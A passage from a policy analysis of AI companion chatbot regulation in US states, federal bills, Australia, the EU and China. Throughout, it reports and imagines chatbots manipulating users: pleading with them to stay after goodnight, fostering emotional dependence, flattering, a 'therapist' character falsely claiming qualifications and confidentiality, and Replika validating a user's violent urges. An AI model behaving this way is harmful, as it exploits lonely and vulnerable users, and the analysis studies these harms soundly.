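States passed their own chatbot laws while Congress debated. JCOTS counts about 100 chatbot bills in 34 states in 2026, and governors had signed 16 of them by the end of July. Adam's Law and New York's ban followed in the autumn, so the year's total is at least 18. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) gives a lower figure of twelve states for the first half of the year, but its list includes New York and California, whose laws at that point dated from 2025.

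Many of these laws copy California's SB 243. They typically require reminders that the chatbot is not human, a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and annual reports. They also restrict chatbots' claims to be licensed professionals, add protections for minors, and exempt many products, such as customer service bots and video game characters. They rely on the state's attorney general to enforce them. JCOTS warns that attorneys general are often short of staff and that most states have no technical agency to explain vague terms, so several states may have similar rules that nobody actively enforces.

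Technology companies and their allies argue that no operator can comply with fifty different sets of rules. Ambrose (2026) warns in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, that a patchwork of laws complicates compliance without protecting children. The existing laws only partly support this argument, because a company can follow the strictest rule where rules differ only in strictness. For example, the eleven states that MultiState names set different intervals for reminders, but an operator that reminded minors every hour and adults every three hours would satisfy all of them.

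This solution has a political drawback, because the strictest state's rules then apply to everyone. If operators applied New York's list nationwide, New York's legislature would decide whether a child in Boise could ask a chatbot to play a pirate, even though nobody in Idaho elected it. Operators could avoid this by running a separate version for each state, which a large company could probably afford more easily than a start-up with five engineers.

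A federal law can set minimum standards that states may exceed (a floor) or bar states from going further (a ceiling). The GUARD Act sets a floor by protecting any state law that is "at least as protective" of chatbot users. Lawyers could dispute whether Adam's Law meets that condition, because it lets children use products that the GUARD Act would close to them. The SAFE BOTs Act, a House bill, is closer to a ceiling. JCOTS reports that it would require disclosures and break reminders for minors and stop states from legislating on the same matters. The CHAT Act has no general clause on state chatbot laws, so courts would have to decide which ones conflicted with it.

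The case for a ceiling is much stronger when the federal standard is demanding. One national rule against pressuring children to stay would be easier to follow than twenty state rules, and would protect children in states that have passed nothing. But a ceiling based mainly on reminders would replace rules that address relationships with rules that would have done almost nothing for Ewan. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September 2026 on a broader Senate draft that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and overridden state AI laws, so it is still undecided what protections a federal law would offer in place of state rules.

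In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order opposing onerous state AI laws, with an exception for child safety. The order cannot repeal a state law, but it can direct federal agencies to challenge one in court. According to JCOTS, the exception led several states to focus on minors. The order may therefore have helped produce laws that leave out lonely adults, whom a rule for all users would have covered at little extra cost.

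### Free speech

The most serious legal objection is that conduct rules regulate speech. When a law restricts speech because of its content, judges usually apply strict scrutiny. The government must then prove that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary, and most laws fail this test. A rule about how a product works, regardless of the content the product produces, faces an easier test.

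Hawley seems to have prepared for strict scrutiny, because the GUARD Act's findings describe protecting children from AI companions as "a compelling governmental interest". Strict scrutiny also requires a law to be narrowly tailored, so a judge would ask why Congress had to exclude every minor when it could have forbidden companions from engaging minors in romance or pressuring them to stay in a conversation. The CHAT Act and Adam's Law would be good evidence that narrower rules were available.

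FIRE argues that states are repeating with chatbots what they tried with social media, where courts blocked several laws for violating the rights of platforms and users. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, users' right to receive information is also a concern in the chatbot suits. Judge Conway let Character Technologies invoke that right, so operators may have an argument even if a court holds that a chatbot has no speech rights of its own.

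Courts have reached different results on social media laws. DLA Piper's *Virginia's social media time-limit law for minors blocked* (March 2026) describes a blocked law that limited minors to one hour a day on each platform unless a parent agreed otherwise. California's default limit of two hours a day on chatbots looks similar enough to be at risk, although Virginia's law also depended partly on content because it exempted platforms for news, sports and games. In June, Judge John Gerrard blocked Nebraska's requirements for age checks and parental consent but left in place a dashboard that lets parents monitor a child's account, according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026). His order, *NE Granting PI in Part and Denying in Part* (2026), required the companies to show that they were likely to win, which is a more demanding standard than having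 a fair chance.

States have won some of these cases. A federal appeals court sided with Ohio that month over its social media law for minors, a decision that Masnick and Gellis, in *netchoice*, attribute to moral panic. In August a judge refused to block California's limits on personalised feeds for minors. Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, reports his reasoning that such a feed is a "mirror" of the user's interests and not protected speech. This argument could help defend a rule on persistent memory, because a chatbot's memory consists largely of what the user told it, but it could not help defend a rule against saying "I love you", since those words go well beyond anything the user supplied.

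Mandatory notices carry a smaller risk. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025) reports that a judge blocked Colorado from requiring platforms to tell minors about the health effects of social media. A reminder that a chatbot is a machine should be easier to defend because, unlike those effects, that fact is undisputed.

In August 2026 JCOTS thought it too early to say whether anyone would challenge a state chatbot law on free-speech grounds, and no court appears to have ruled on such a challenge since. The closest AI case is a suit that Musk's company xAI filed in July over a Minnesota law against software that digitally undresses people. Masnick and Gellis argued in *strict scrutiny* that the law was far too broad, even though its target deserved condemnation. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) reports that in September, in what appears to be the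 same case, a judge ruled against Musk's side because it had waited almost three months to sue. The ruling did not address free speech, but it gives operators who intend to challenge New York's law a reason to do so soon.

These decisions favour rules about features over rules about words, and JCOTS likewise advises Virginia to target design features instead of content. However, the evidence is stronger for rules about words, such as a ban on discouraging users from leaving, than for rules about features such as memory and notifications. Legislators can reduce this conflict by regulating what operators train and test for. For example, they could require operators to measure how often their chatbots discourage users from leaving and to reduce that rate.

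### Anonymity and age checks

An age check designed to find children also has to examine adults. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, made this argument in a November 2026 suit against Vermont, claiming that the state's law on age-appropriate design would push websites to collect sensitive information from every user (Sugue, 2026, *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law*).

The privacy concern is greater for chatbots than for most websites. People tell companion chatbots about affairs, illnesses and thoughts of suicide, often because nobody knows who they are. The GUARD Act would tie a user's account to an identity document or to records derived from one. It would limit the data operators may collect, require them to encrypt it and forbid them to sell it. But they could keep it for as long as is "reasonably necessary" to comply, and having to repeat the checks would give them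 a reason to keep it longer.

New York's rules on alternative methods and data deletion show that a law can require less intrusive age checks. Ambrose prefers a "child flag", which a parent would switch on when setting up a device and which apps would have to respect. Adults would not have to reveal anything. But the flag works only if a parent thinks to use it, and Ewan's mother did not know there was anything to block.

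Courts may tolerate some of these burdens. In March 2026 a federal appeals court declined to find California's age-estimation requirement for online platforms unconstitutional on its face, according to Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice’s California Internet Law Win is Partly Reversed* (2026). Estimating ages is less demanding than verifying them, so the decision supports California's approach more than the GUARD Act's. Conduct rules that apply to everyone avoid these burdens because they don't depend on knowing a user's age.

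### Losing help as well as harm

Ambrose argues that banning chatbots for all minors would cut children off from useful tools instead of addressing particular dangers. The objection has some force against the GUARD Act, whose definition includes exchanges in which a user discloses emotions. A 16-year-old who has just been dumped and is afraid to tell his friends might find that every chatbot he tries either denies him access or changes the subject.

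Supporters of a ban can answer that the benefits for children are mostly unproven, since the studies in which companions eased loneliness largely involved adults. They can add that children would keep their homework tools, and that a simple ban leaves operators fewer excuses than a duty to take reasonable measures. These points are fair, but they support a ban on romantic characters for minors better than a ban on any chatbot that responds to sadness. Young people who lose access to a well-supervised assistant may also move to an obscure app that ignores the law.

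Carelessly written conduct rules can also cut off help. The CHAT Act would require companions to refer a suicidal child to a crisis line, but forbid them to provide "crisis counseling or de-escalation services" to minors. The second rule is presumably meant to keep software from acting as a therapist. But if a girl writes that she is holding a packet of pills, a chatbot that gives her the number may not be allowed to ask her to put the packet in another room while she calls. The bill would also require the operator to notify a parent without unreasonable delay, with no exception for a child whose parent is the danger. California's law has such an exception, which Congress could copy in one line.

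## Australia's safety code and the European Union's ban on exploiting vulnerability

Australia has had enforceable national rules on chatbots since March 2026. Companies drafted the rules, and a specialist regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, approved and enforces them. The European Union has instead banned AI systems that exploit vulnerability, including that of some adults. Neither set of rules specifies what a chatbot may say when a user wants to leave.

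### How the Australian code works

Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 allows the eSafety Commissioner to direct an industry to write its own code. The Commissioner did so in July 2024, according to the Commissioner's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide*. Industry bodies then wrote drafts and consulted the public. The Commissioner registers a draft if it provides "appropriate community safeguards", a test quoted in the Commissioner's *Age-Restricted Material Codes fact sheet* (2026). Registration makes the code binding on the whole industry, including companies that did not help draft it. Penalties can reach A$49.9 million, Fraser and colleagues report.

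This process produced nine codes, one for each part of the online industry, listed in HSF Kramer's *New online safety codes require age verification for explicit content* (2025). Companion apps and general-purpose assistants mostly fall under the code for "designated internet services", a broad category that also includes pornography sites and file storage. A companion character inside a social network falls under the social media code instead. The Commissioner registered the designated internet services code on 9 September 2025, and it took effect on 9 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code (Class 1C and Class 2 Material)*.

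An operator must first assess, in writing, the risk that its chatbot will produce restricted material. This includes pornography, violent material, simulated gambling, and content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. If the risk is high, the operator must check users' ages, control access and monitor how well these measures work. If the risk is medium, the operator can either check ages or limit what the chatbot produces with safeguards that it must regularly test and update. ChatGPT and Copilot need safeguards but not age checks, while a chatbot that advertises sexual conversation must make users prove their age, according to AAP's *Crackdown on 'lawful but awful' content to protect kids*.

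These rules govern content, so the operator of Ewan's chatbot could have assessed its risks correctly and filtered its output perfectly without changing any of his conversations.

The code does much more to hold companies accountable. Fraser and colleagues report that operators must accept complaints, refer some of them to the Commissioner, submit annual compliance reports and appoint trust and safety staff. The code also covers platforms that distribute AI models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, which must require their customers to comply with it. The Commissioner can therefore put pressure on a platform when the company behind a companion app is tiny and based abroad.

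The Commissioner's office took a similar approach just before the code took effect. A review had found that more than half of the leading AI platforms had not announced any steps to comply, according to LatestLY's *Australia AI Crackdown*. *Australia turns its AI crackdown on the gatekeepers* (2026) reports that the office warned it could act against "gatekeeper services such as search engines and app stores". Cutting off an app through these services comes close to the "off switch" Fraser called for soon after Sewell Setzer's death became public, which would let regulators remove harmful AI systems from the market.

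In April 2026 eSafety said it would monitor how companies put the codes into practice. By November the Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, was arguing that regulators also need the power and skill to examine AI systems themselves, because companies' policies and assurances do not establish whether safeguards work (Telecompaper, *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*). This is a weakness in the code, which relies heavily on operators' own risk assessments and reports.

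Fraser and colleagues still consider the code the most balanced of the regimes they compared, because it combines companies' technical knowledge with real penalties. The paper discloses that one of them, Raffaele Ciriello, has an honorary advisory role with the Commissioner. They also warn that a regulator working so closely with industry may come to share its views, and that compliance may become box-ticking.

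They mainly criticise the code for containing few measures on relationships. They suggest that the Commissioner could address this without a new law, by using guidance on risk assessments to make operators consider dependence and send distressed users towards safer help. However, the assessments concern restricted material, and a chatbot can make a child dependent without producing any, so an operator could reasonably object that such guidance went beyond the code.

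### A general duty of care

Fraser and colleagues think a longer list of risks would not be enough, and they argue for a general duty of care. They base their argument on power, saying that those who benefit from other people's reliance should owe them something in return. They find this principle in negligence, consumer law and employment law, among other fields. The duty would add to specific rules without replacing them, and following every rule would not by itself prove that an operator had taken care. They suggest that courts could limit the duty with familiar ideas such as reasonableness, but leave the details to later work.

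Australia's Parliament adopted a duty of this kind on 25 November 2026, when it passed the Digital Duty of Care Act (Smalley, 2026, *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*). The Act covers chatbot providers as well as social media, games and apps, according to Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms*.

The Australian Government's draft *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), published in September, shows how the duty was meant to work. An operator must provide a safe online environment "so far as is reasonably practicable". It must assess foreseeable risks at least once a year, and again before any change that could add new ones. What is reasonably practicable depends on how likely and how serious the harm is, what the operator knew or should have known, and what remedies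 exist. It also depends on whether the cost or the loss of privacy would be grossly disproportionate to the risk.

The table applies that test to four measures an operator might consider.

| Possible measure | Risk of harm | Cost, including privacy | Would the draft duty require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the chatbot encouraging suicide | Rare but extremely serious | Low | Yes, for all users |
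| Stop it hinting at a secret when a child says goodnight | Adults stayed longer in experiments, but each delay does little harm | Almost none | Probably, if repeated delays could add up to serious harm |
| Switch off memory for children | The evidence is mostly users' own accounts | A less useful chatbot, but more privacy | Unclear |
| Look for signs of emotional dependence in adults | Serious in a few cases | Software has to analyse intimate chats | Probably not, because adults are protected only from listed harms |

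An advantage of a flexible duty is that Parliament did not have to foresee the goodnight hint, and an operator that knew about the tactic would struggle to explain why it had not made such an easy change. The drawback is that two careful operators could read the same studies and make opposite choices about memory, and neither would know which was right until the Commissioner acted.

The draft was written mainly with social media in mind. The design features it names include endless feeds, recommendations and disappearing posts, but not personas, memory or messages that a chatbot sends unprompted. The list is open-ended, so the duty could still cover those features, but operators would have to work that out for themselves.

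The House of Representatives added a clause about chatbots on 28 October, after Prime Minister Anthony Albanese expressed alarm about people who call a chatbot their best friend. The clause covers material or conduct that "simulates emotional intimacy" and also fosters a child's dependence on it "in place of human relationships", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026). Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* notes that children may still use chatbots.

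If the Senate left this clause unchanged, it is the closest that Australian law comes to a conduct standard. But an inspector would find it as hard to apply as the "emotional dependency" rule in the CHAT Act. The words "in place of human relationships" may also make it hardest to apply to the loneliest children. Ewan's chatbot plainly simulated intimacy, but he had few friends, so its operator could claim that it had not replaced any human relationships.

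The draft lets the Commissioner publish guidelines, which could make the duty much more certain and could include a list of forbidden behaviours like California's. But the draft would also repeal the existing industry codes a year after the Act receives royal assent. Mallesons' *Digital duty of care* (2026) also describes this change. Fraser and colleagues wanted a general duty and specific rules to operate together. A witness quoted in the Parliament of Australia's *Complementary and alternate approaches to online safety* had made the same point about a duty of care: "You could do both at the same time." If the final Act keeps the repeal, operators will lose a detailed code and may get only non-binding guidelines to replace it.

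Smalley reports that American officials called the plan's requirements vague and also feared "rigid, one-size-fits-all platform design requirements". These complaints are compatible, because a vague duty gives a great deal of power to whoever interprets it. The Australian opposition made a similar point when it objected to the communications minister's power over lawful speech in the Liberal Party of Australia's *Coalition opposes Labor's digital duty of care bill it's current form*.

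Uncertainty matters more when penalties are large. Companies could face multibillion-dollar fines under the new law, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026), and Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) reports that Australians will also gain new powers to pursue damages. An operator that cannot tell how much warmth the duty allows may exclude children, the outcome Governor Newsom feared when he vetoed California's AB 1064. The best answer to this objection is to keep the general duty but let operators rely on published examples for everyday situations, such as a child saying goodnight.

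Adults gain much less. The draft protects them from a list of serious harms, such as encouragement of suicide, but the list doesn't include fostering affection or dependence. An AI companion that kept a widower awake until three every morning by saying it felt hurt would probably not breach the duty. Fraser and colleagues propose a duty to act in users' best interests, which would cover him.

### Article 5 of the EU's AI Act

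The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, explicitly protects some vulnerable adults. Article 5 bans a short list of AI practices, and the bans have applied since February 2025. Article 5(1)(b) forbids AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system's aim or effect is to materially distort the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Fines for violations can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

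Ilse is 41 and has had severe depression for six years. Each night, when she tells her companion app that she is going to sleep, it begs her to stay and asks what it has done wrong. She usually stays for another hour. She has also stopped going to the evening support group her doctor recommended. To show that the app broke Article 5(1)(b), a regulator would have to prove three things.

**Vulnerability.** Ilse's six years of depression would probably count as a disability. If she had been miserable for six weeks after a divorce, the ban might not have stopped the app from saying the same things to her. BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, examined the ban in a report written by a law clinic at the Paris university Sciences Po. It points out that the European Commission's guidelines don't extend this protection to loneliness or grief, and that temporary disabilities may not qualify either.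 Yet BEUC believes companion apps target lonely and grieving people most.

The regulator would also have to show that the app exploited Ilse's illness. The operator could reply that its chatbot sends every user messages pleading with them to stay, whether they are ill or not. That defence would be much weaker if the app had stored what Ilse wrote about her depression and sent her stronger pleas on her bad days.

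**Distorted behaviour.** The regulator would need to prove only that the app had the effect of keeping Ilse awake, not that the operator intended it. The farewell experiments by De Freitas and colleagues would help, but they found delays of seconds or minutes, and the regulator would have to explain why Ilse stayed an extra hour. She might have stayed because she could not sleep. The best evidence would be a comparison between nights when the app displayed messages pleading with her to stay and nights when it only said goodnight, but only the operator has those records.

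**Significant harm.** The Commission's 2021 proposal mentioned psychological harm, but the final text refers only to "significant harm". BEUC's summary suggests that this often excludes psychological harm. Its detailed analysis, however, accepts that the guidelines cover psychological harm, along with physical, financial and economic harm, and argues that the threshold is too high. BEUC concludes from the guidelines' examples that a companion crosses the threshold when it creates dependency or addiction that can lead to self-harm or harm to others. It objects that this allows manipulation below that threshold.

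Ilse has lost sleep and stopped going to her support group, but depression often causes both, so it is hard to establish how much the app contributed. The words "reasonably likely" allow the regulator to act before serious harm occurs. It would still need evidence that this kind of pleading tends to cause such harm, and research on long-term use of companion apps mostly shows correlations.

BEUC wants psychological harm to count without any link to physical injury or material loss, perhaps using definitions from the World Health Organization. This would settle whether worsening depression is serious enough, but not whether the app caused it. A rule against pressing users to stay after they say goodbye would avoid the questions of causation, disability and distortion.

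Article 5(1)(a) separately bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It does not require the person to belong to a vulnerable group, so it could protect someone after a divorce. BEUC explains that "purposefully" refers to the product's intended use, not the developer's state of mind. But the regulator must still prove significant harm and show that the technique appreciably impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision. Ilse knows that the app is software and that she ought to sleep. BEUC argues that people may be aware of a deception and still be too absorbed to resist it. That describes Ilse well, but a court might hesitate to call her decision uninformed.

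### Disclosure and consumer protection

The AI Act imposes a much lighter duty on companions that Article 5 does not ban. Fraser noted in his earlier article that the Act does not classify them as high-risk, so their providers essentially only have to tell users that they are interacting with AI. Article 50 contains this duty, which the Act scheduled to apply from August 2026, with an exception where it is already obvious that they are. The duty would not stop Ilse's app from begging her to stay every night.

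A test in BEUC's report shows that a chatbot character can undermine an accurate notice displayed on the same screen. Over six weeks, testers played three vulnerable people, each on a different service. One of them, "Maya", told a "therapist" character on Character.AI about domestic violence. A line below the chat stated throughout that the character was not a real person, but the character alternately claimed and denied being a qualified professional and repeatedly assured her that the conversations would stay confidential. It presented itself as adequate support and gave her little practical help in finding anyone else. A test with one invented user cannot measure how often this happens, and the testers did not follow a fixed script.

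The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive may do more for adults. Its usual test is how a practice would affect an average, reasonably informed consumer, which does not suit Ilse. But when a practice targets an identifiable group that is vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, the test is how it would affect an average member of that group. Commission guidance from 2021 also treats vulnerability as changing with the situation. A regulator could use that guidance to argue for protecting a recently widowed man, whom Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act probably does not cover.

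The directive concerns commercial decisions, so it applies most clearly when an app uses affection to sell something. BEUC's testers found that Replika put voice messages, selfies and "secret messages" behind a paywall, and increasingly urged the user to subscribe when the conversation became emotional or sexual. If Ilse's app charged €10 to reveal how much it missed her, the regulator would have an obvious sale to examine. The regulator would have a harder case if the app only kept her talking for free, because it would have to argue that staying on a commercial service is itself a commercial decision.

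BEUC considers the directive outdated because it does not properly cover manipulative design. It wants a Digital Fairness Act that would ban addictive features and exploitative personalisation, and stop AI systems from impersonating licensed professionals. The European Commission scheduled its proposal for the act for late 2026. The European Parliament and the member states must then agree on a text, so operators will probably not have to follow any such law for some years.

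Ilse would also find it hard to win compensation. BEUC regrets that the Commission withdrew a proposed AI liability directive, which leaves people who allege harm with a heavy burden of proof. It adds that existing product liability law does not compensate psychological harm. A revised Product Liability Directive partly fills this gap by covering software and medically recognised psychological damage, but it applies only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Ilse would still have to show that the app was defective and had made her illness worse.

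### Italy's action against Replika

The best-known European action against a companion app relied on privacy law. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In May 2025 it fined Luka €5 million. According to BEUC, the Garante found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data, had an inadequate privacy policy, and did not check users' ages properly. The Garante also opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained its AI model.

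The Garante was concerned about Replika's relationship with its users, but its findings were about data because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has no rule against a chatbot flirting with a lonely person. The GDPR did allow the Garante to act against an American company years before the AI Act's bans applied, without having to prove that Replika had harmed anyone.

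BEUC's testers used Replika in December 2025 and January 2026, several months after the fine. By then, Replika's privacy policy listed a legal basis for each use of data. When a tester gave an age under 18 at sign-up, Replika refused the account and blocked the email address, whereas Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI let the tester try again with the same address and a different age. When a tester hinted in a chat at being younger than stated, Replika stopped and asked the user to confirm that they were an adult. These checks still relied on what users said about themselves, so a 14-year-old who lied consistently could get in. The tests cannot prove that the fine caused the improvements, but the improvements concern the same problems the Garante identified.

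Replika had become better at keeping children out and at responding to a crisis, but it still encouraged adult users to become attached. The testers posed as "Mark", who wanted a girlfriend-like companion. The app began to flirt while still in its "friend" mode, proposed dates, and awarded more points for longer and bolder messages. When Mark said he sometimes wanted to beat women, it validated his feelings. It did send helpline details when he expressed suicidal thoughts.

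Privacy law could go further than the Garante's findings did. Ilse's depression is health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly than ordinary personal data. An operator normally needs her explicit consent to store it, and BEUC doubts that someone in distress, or under constant manipulation, can freely give it. Replika's policy treats sharing sensitive information in the chat as consent to processing it. A regulator could challenge that policy and ask why an app needs to keep a record of a user's illness at all. If the regulator won, the app could no longer use Ilse's medical history to time its pleas to her.

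But an app can answer "goodnight" with a plea to stay without using any stored data about the user. Privacy law is therefore better suited to controlling memory, personalised notifications and age checks than the words of a reply. A regulator that used privacy law to suppress affection altogether could also hurt the people it meant to protect. Fraser and colleagues report that when Replika itself tried to reduce overdependence, users protested and described a sense of emotional loss.

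## China's rules on human-like AI services

China forbids operators from encouraging emotional dependence in users of any age, so its rules protect adults more directly than Australia's or Europe's. The Cyberspace Administration of China (2025), the national internet regulator known as the CAC, published a draft on 27 December 2025. It issued the final version, the Interim Measures for the Administration of AI Anthropomorphic Interaction Services, with four other government bodies on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. The law firm City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) translates all 32 final articles into Japanese, and Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises them in English.

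The Legal Daily commentary *从拟人化互动服务管理看人工智能治理中的规范延展* (2026) describes the measures as a move from governing content to governing relationships. It argues that regulators have to examine a product's design and purpose when each message is acceptable but together they amount to emotional manipulation. Ewan's conversations closely fit that description.

### Which services the measures cover

Article 2 of the final text covers services that simulate a person's character, thinking and way of talking, and that offer the Chinese public "sustained" emotional interaction. The draft covered emotional interaction of any length. The final text also excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research, unless they involve sustained emotional interaction. Ewan's chatbot would therefore have started outside the rules, as a chemistry tutor, and come under them some weeks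 later, though no one could have identified the exact date.

The features that create such a relationship are easier to identify. In Science and Technology Daily's *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026), the computer scientist Sang Jitao points to long-term memory and assigned characters. But people disagree about what counts as "emotional", the law professor Xue Jun says in *AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别“野蛮生长” 专家详解大厂“急刹车”后还有哪些难题* (Song and Wen, 2026). Latham & Watkins think the measures probably don't reach providers based abroad.

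### Flattery, dependence and leaving

Article 8 of the final text forbids operators from using emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests, from "excessively catering to users", and from inducing dependence or addiction. The ban on excessive catering could cover a chatbot that agrees every night that Ewan's mother is unreasonable, a case California's law may miss. *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (Zhong, 2026) reports a mother's account of a boy whose AI always went along with him. When another parent warned him that he was too near the edge of some steps, he was angry at the interference. This is only one account, but it illustrates the harm that the clause addresses.

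The clause also mentions damage to the user's real relationships, and translators disagree about how this relates to dependence. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* treats the two as alternatives, so either would break the rule. In City-Yuwa's translation, a regulator would have to show both. On that reading, the rule would be weakest for lonely people, as is Australia's clause on emotional intimacy.

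Article 10 forbids operators from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' minds or induce addiction. The draft had a very similar rule about design goals. An operator is unlikely to write down such a goal, so a regulator would probably have to infer it from training objectives and internal experiments.

Article 18 requires operators to tell users that they are dealing with AI, to remind them of this prominently if they show signs of overdependence, and to prompt them to watch the time after two hours of continuous use. Yao Rong, an education professor quoted by Zhong, says that children may gradually stop caring whether they are talking to a machine, and that pop-ups alone don't prove an operator has done its duty.

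The most useful rule is probably Article 19. When a user asks to leave by clicking, speaking or typing a keyword, the operator must stop the service promptly and may not obstruct the user by continuing the interaction. The draft already forbade obstruction but didn't mention continuing the interaction, a tactic very close to what De Freitas and colleagues tested. The rule would protect Ilse, whose app sends messages begging her to stay, without requiring proof of illness or harm. But it is unclear whether "goodnight" counts as a request to leave.

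### When a user is in distress

Article 13 of the final text sets two levels of response. If an operator finds that a user is experiencing extreme emotion, the chatbot must promptly write something calming and encourage the user to seek help. If the user clearly expresses an intention to commit suicide or harm themselves, or is suffering a major financial loss, the operator must intervene with practical help and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

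The draft required a human to take over the conversation once a user explicitly mentioned carrying out suicide or self-harm. The final text made this optional, probably because of the cost, since a large service would need trained staff at all hours. But a person could recognize that a user was playing a character in a story, or ask what she meant. Under the final text, an operator may call a user's father without any employee having read the chat.

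The operator will usually have a number to call, because Article 12 requires it to collect every user's age and the details of a guardian or emergency contact. The draft required contact details only from minors and older people. California's crisis protocol makes an exception for parents who are the source of the danger, but neither version of China's rules makes one for any contact. For example, a woman who writes that she wants to die because her husband beats her may have registered him as her contact years earlier.

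### Children

In a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors, over a fifth said they wanted to chat only with AI, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots amid emotional dependency* (2026). The draft rules would have let operators offer emotional companionship to any minor whose guardian explicitly agreed. Article 14 of the final text instead bans virtual relatives, virtual partners and similar intimate relationships for everyone under 18, even with a guardian's consent. Other human-like services need a guardian's consent only for children under 14.

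Ewan is 14, so an operator in China would not need his mother's consent. His chatbot posed as a friend, and the article doesn't say whether a close friendship counts as an intimate relationship. The general rules on dependence and leaving would still apply to him.

Operators must also provide a mode for minors with time limits and regular reminders of reality. Guardians must be able to receive safety alerts, see a summary of the child's use, block particular characters and limit spending. An operator that identifies a user as a minor must switch the account to this mode or take other measures under national rules, and must offer a way to appeal.

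Some companies have gone beyond these requirements. Beijing Daily's *“AI陪伴”新规下监管如何真正落地* (2026) reports that the companion app Xingye locks minors out from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. According to Just Security, ByteDance's companion app Maoxiang limits minors to four characters, all tutors of some kind. But the app's privacy policy says only that it "may" require age verification. China's national identity numbers make age checks easier than in the United States, but a child can register with an adult's number.

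### Older people

Just Security reports that more than half of China's 323 million people aged 60 and over live without their children. *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (Yang, 2026) describes Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old retired teacher who has talked to her smart speaker every day for two years. She asks about the weather and whether she can eat sweet potatoes with diabetes, and she thanks it when it answers. Few people would want a rule that stopped her from having these conversations.

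The draft would have required operators to guide older users to name an emergency contact, and to notify that person if the user's life, health or property was in danger. It would also have banned operators from simulating an older user's relatives or other people with a particular tie to the user. The final text removed both provisions from the article on older people, Article 15, though the general duties on emergency contacts now cover older users. Under Article 15, operators need only guide older people towards healthy use, display risks prominently, answer their questions and requests for help promptly, and protect their legal rights.

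The ban on imitating relatives had a good purpose, since an 80-year-old with failing memory might believe that the voice is her son's, stop calling her real son, or buy what the voice recommends. But the ban allowed no exceptions, even for people who want such an imitation and know what it is. China Newsweek's *擦边”，一夜终结* (2026) reports that after her boyfriend died in a car accident, Yang Shuming cloned his voice for a chatbot and gave it their shared memories, hoping it would help her recover. The article doesn't describe her as elderly, but an older widow could want the same thing. A narrower rule could have allowed an imitation that the user had asked for, while forbidding it to claim to be the real person or to ask for money.

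Age is also a crude test of who needs protection. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the final measures for identifying vulnerable groups by a single criterion and propose adding mental condition. The general rules protect Ilse, who is 41 and depressed, but operators owe her no special duty. Adding her condition would create another problem, because the operator would have to learn about her illness before it could treat her differently.

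### From the draft to the final text

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive catering to users | No explicit rule | Forbidden, together with inducing dependence |
| Detecting emotions | Operator must assess users' emotions and degree of dependence | Operator must identify safety risks and be able to warn of overdependence |
| Explicit suicidal intent | A human takes over and the operator calls a contact | Operator intervenes and calls a contact |
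| Companions for minors | Allowed with a guardian's consent | Virtual relatives and partners banned |
| Imitating an older user's relatives | Banned | No specific rule |
| Training on chats | Separate consent needed for all chat data | Separate consent needed only for sensitive personal information |
| Users who pose a serious safety concern | Operator restricts them and reports to the authorities | No such duty |
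| Fines under the measures | None | Up to 200,000 yuan |

The final text is stricter than the draft about children and flattery, but it relaxes the rules on training data and weakens the safety assessment. Under the draft, an operator would have had to assess its compliance with nearly all its duties, including design goals, reminders and letting users leave. The final text's list of what to assess includes crisis response, time spent, protections for minors and older people, and complaints, among other matters. Just Security points out that the list has no separate category for emotional dependence, so an operator could file a complete report without counting how often its chatbot discourages people from leaving.

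### Assessments, app stores and the first months of enforcement

An operator must file a safety assessment with the provincial internet regulator when it launches or substantially changes a human-like service, and when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. It must also register its algorithm under earlier rules on recommendation systems. App stores must check both filings and refuse, suspend or remove apps that break the rules. The provincial regulator reviews the assessments every year and can inspect an operator that failed to do one.

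The fines are small for a large company. They range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious violations or refusal to correct them, and reach 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) when someone's life or health is harmed. The stronger penalties are stopping a service and keeping it out of app stores.

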